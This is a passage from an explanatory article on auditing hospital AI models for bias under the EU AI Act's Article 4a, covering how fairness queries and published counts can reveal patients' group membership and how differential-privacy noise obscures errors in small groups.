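3. Only authorised people with confidentiality duties have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The organisation records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

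The first condition should be easy to meet for rare groups, because synthetic data often lose those groups' features. The fourth is the hardest to meet for a shared model. The five hospitals could each check their own patients, but they couldn't rely on Article 4a to pool the patients' race or disability records or to give them to an outside auditor. They would have to exchange statistics instead, and a statistic about very few people can reveal someone's group.

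The fifth condition complicates later checks, because a hospital that deletes the sensitive data after correcting a bias may have to collect it again when it updates the model.

The European Commission had proposed that the exception require only that the processing be necessary, but the Council and Parliament insisted on strict necessity, as Cuatrecasas explains. The EU's data-protection authorities had recommended the stricter standard in January, according to the National Law Review. The digital-rights group EDRi still thinks the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data (*AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026). For organisations outside the high-risk duties, Article 4a permits bias checks but doesn't require them.

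### How a fairness result reveals someone's group

One way to limit access to patients' group membership is to separate the developers who build a model from a compliance team that knows the groups. The developers send the team their model's predictions and receive only a fairness result. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) showed in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* that developers can still learn a patient's group from a single query.

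Suppose a developer wants to know whether a particular patient in the readmission data has the blood disorder. The developer submits a fake model that flags only her and asks for the difference in flag rates between the two groups:

| | Flag rate, blood disorder | Flag rate, everyone else | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has the disorder | 1 of 50 (2%) | 0% | 2 |
| She doesn't | 0% | 1 of 9,950 (0.01%) | −0.01 |

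The answer reveals her diagnosis. Hamman's team also showed that when one group is small, a developer can recover everyone's group with far fewer questions than there are patients. If the small group has 50 of 10,000 patients, the number of questions is in the hundreds, ignoring a constant factor. A compliance team could refuse obviously fake models, but a series of realistic ones can also leak information. Ferry's experiments showed that even a published claim that a model is fair can help an attacker reconstruct patients' traits.

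Publishing tables of counts has a similar weakness. Cohen and Nissim prove that releasing a single exact count passes their test for preventing singling out, but releasing a collection of counts can fail it. The number of counts needed to fail grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of people. An audit that reports errors by race, sex, age band, diagnosis and hospital soon involves publishing dozens of counts.

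Hospitals and statistical agencies often withhold small counts. The US Medicare agency, for example, does not allow counts from 1 to 10 to be published. Withholding a count works only if nobody can calculate it from the other figures. If a hospital reports 5,008 missed diagnoses in total and 5,000 in the majority group, the remaining group must have eight. To prevent this, the hospital has to withhold a second figure as well. The EDPB's draft guidelines give a similar example with salaries. If a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total and five of them earn €480,000 combined, the sixth earns €70,000.

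Suppressing data from the smallest groups can protect privacy, but it also leaves them out of the fairness audit. Ellrott and colleagues note that removing infrequent samples reduces leakage from shared genetic statistics. They also recommend reporting a model's performance for every hospital and subgroup with confidence intervals, and no longer combining hospitals' updates if performance gaps exceed a limit. A hospital can't report performance or check for gaps for a group whose samples it has removed.

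### Why noise hides errors in the smallest groups

Adding random noise lets a hospital publish a result for every group. Suppose it checks how often a model misses an illness, and the number of ill patients in each group is already public. The hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each group's count of missed patients.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 25,000 | 20 |
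| Missed by the model | 5,000 | 8 |
| True miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| Noise compared with the count | 0.1% | 63% |
| Miss rate after noise, within one standard deviation | 19.98% to 20.02% | 15% to 65% |

The model misses ill patients twice as often in the small group, but the published figures could easily show no difference or the reverse. For Laplace noise, which differential privacy commonly uses for counts, this standard deviation corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.28. About one time in 20, the noisy count for the small group would be zero or less, which would hide the model's errors in that group.

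Chance also affects the small group's true rate. For a 20-point gap to exceed two standard errors, the group would need about 24 ill patients without noise and about 65 with this noise. A hospital that sees 20 such patients a year could combine just over three years of results and add noise once, but it would meanwhile be using a model that may be biased against these patients.

Less noise would help. At an epsilon of 1, chance would cause more error than the noise, as it did for the single published rates compared earlier. But privacy loss adds up over repeated audits, and ten such counts covering the same patient could use a total epsilon of 10.

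Under Article 4a, an authorised team inside the hospital may look at exact results, without added noise, so it can find and correct a bias before publishing anything. Noise in the published results then affects only what outsiders can verify. A rare group spread over several hospitals remains a problem, because each hospital has too few of these patients to detect a bias alone. The hospitals need to combine their counts, but if five hospitals each add noise with a standard deviation of 5 before sharing, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 11.

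### Who adds the noise, and who answers

Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics* compares two ways of collecting group data for a fairness check. In the central version, an organisation receives the true answers and adds noise to the totals, so people must trust the organisation. In the local version, known as local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise to their answer before sending it.

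Local noise protects people better from the organisation but is much worse for small groups. Suppose 10,000 people report whether they have the blood disorder, with an epsilon of 1. The central version adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the total. With randomised response, a standard local method in which each device sometimes reverses the answer, the standard deviation is about 96, so the organisation could not tell whether 50 people had the disorder or none did. A hospital has little reason to use the local version for diagnoses it already holds, but that version might suit an app that asks users about race or disability.

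Better privacy may make people more willing to answer questions about their group. Partnership on AI cites research on the US census in which a citizenship question led people to skip more questions and be less likely to report Hispanic household members. If the people most worried about exposure leave the group question blank, the audit will miss them, whatever method protects the answers. Adding noise to the answers also can't correct a form that offers no suitable category, such as one that lists only "male" and "female".

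Partnership on AI recommends clear consent, simple ways to withdraw and a fixed retention period. Its example is digital IDs in Apple Wallet, where users can choose to share data for bias checks and the data are used for only 90 days. Ninety days may be enough for a service with millions of users, but with the same limit, a hospital that sees 20 ill patients from a small group each year would have data on only about five of them at a time.
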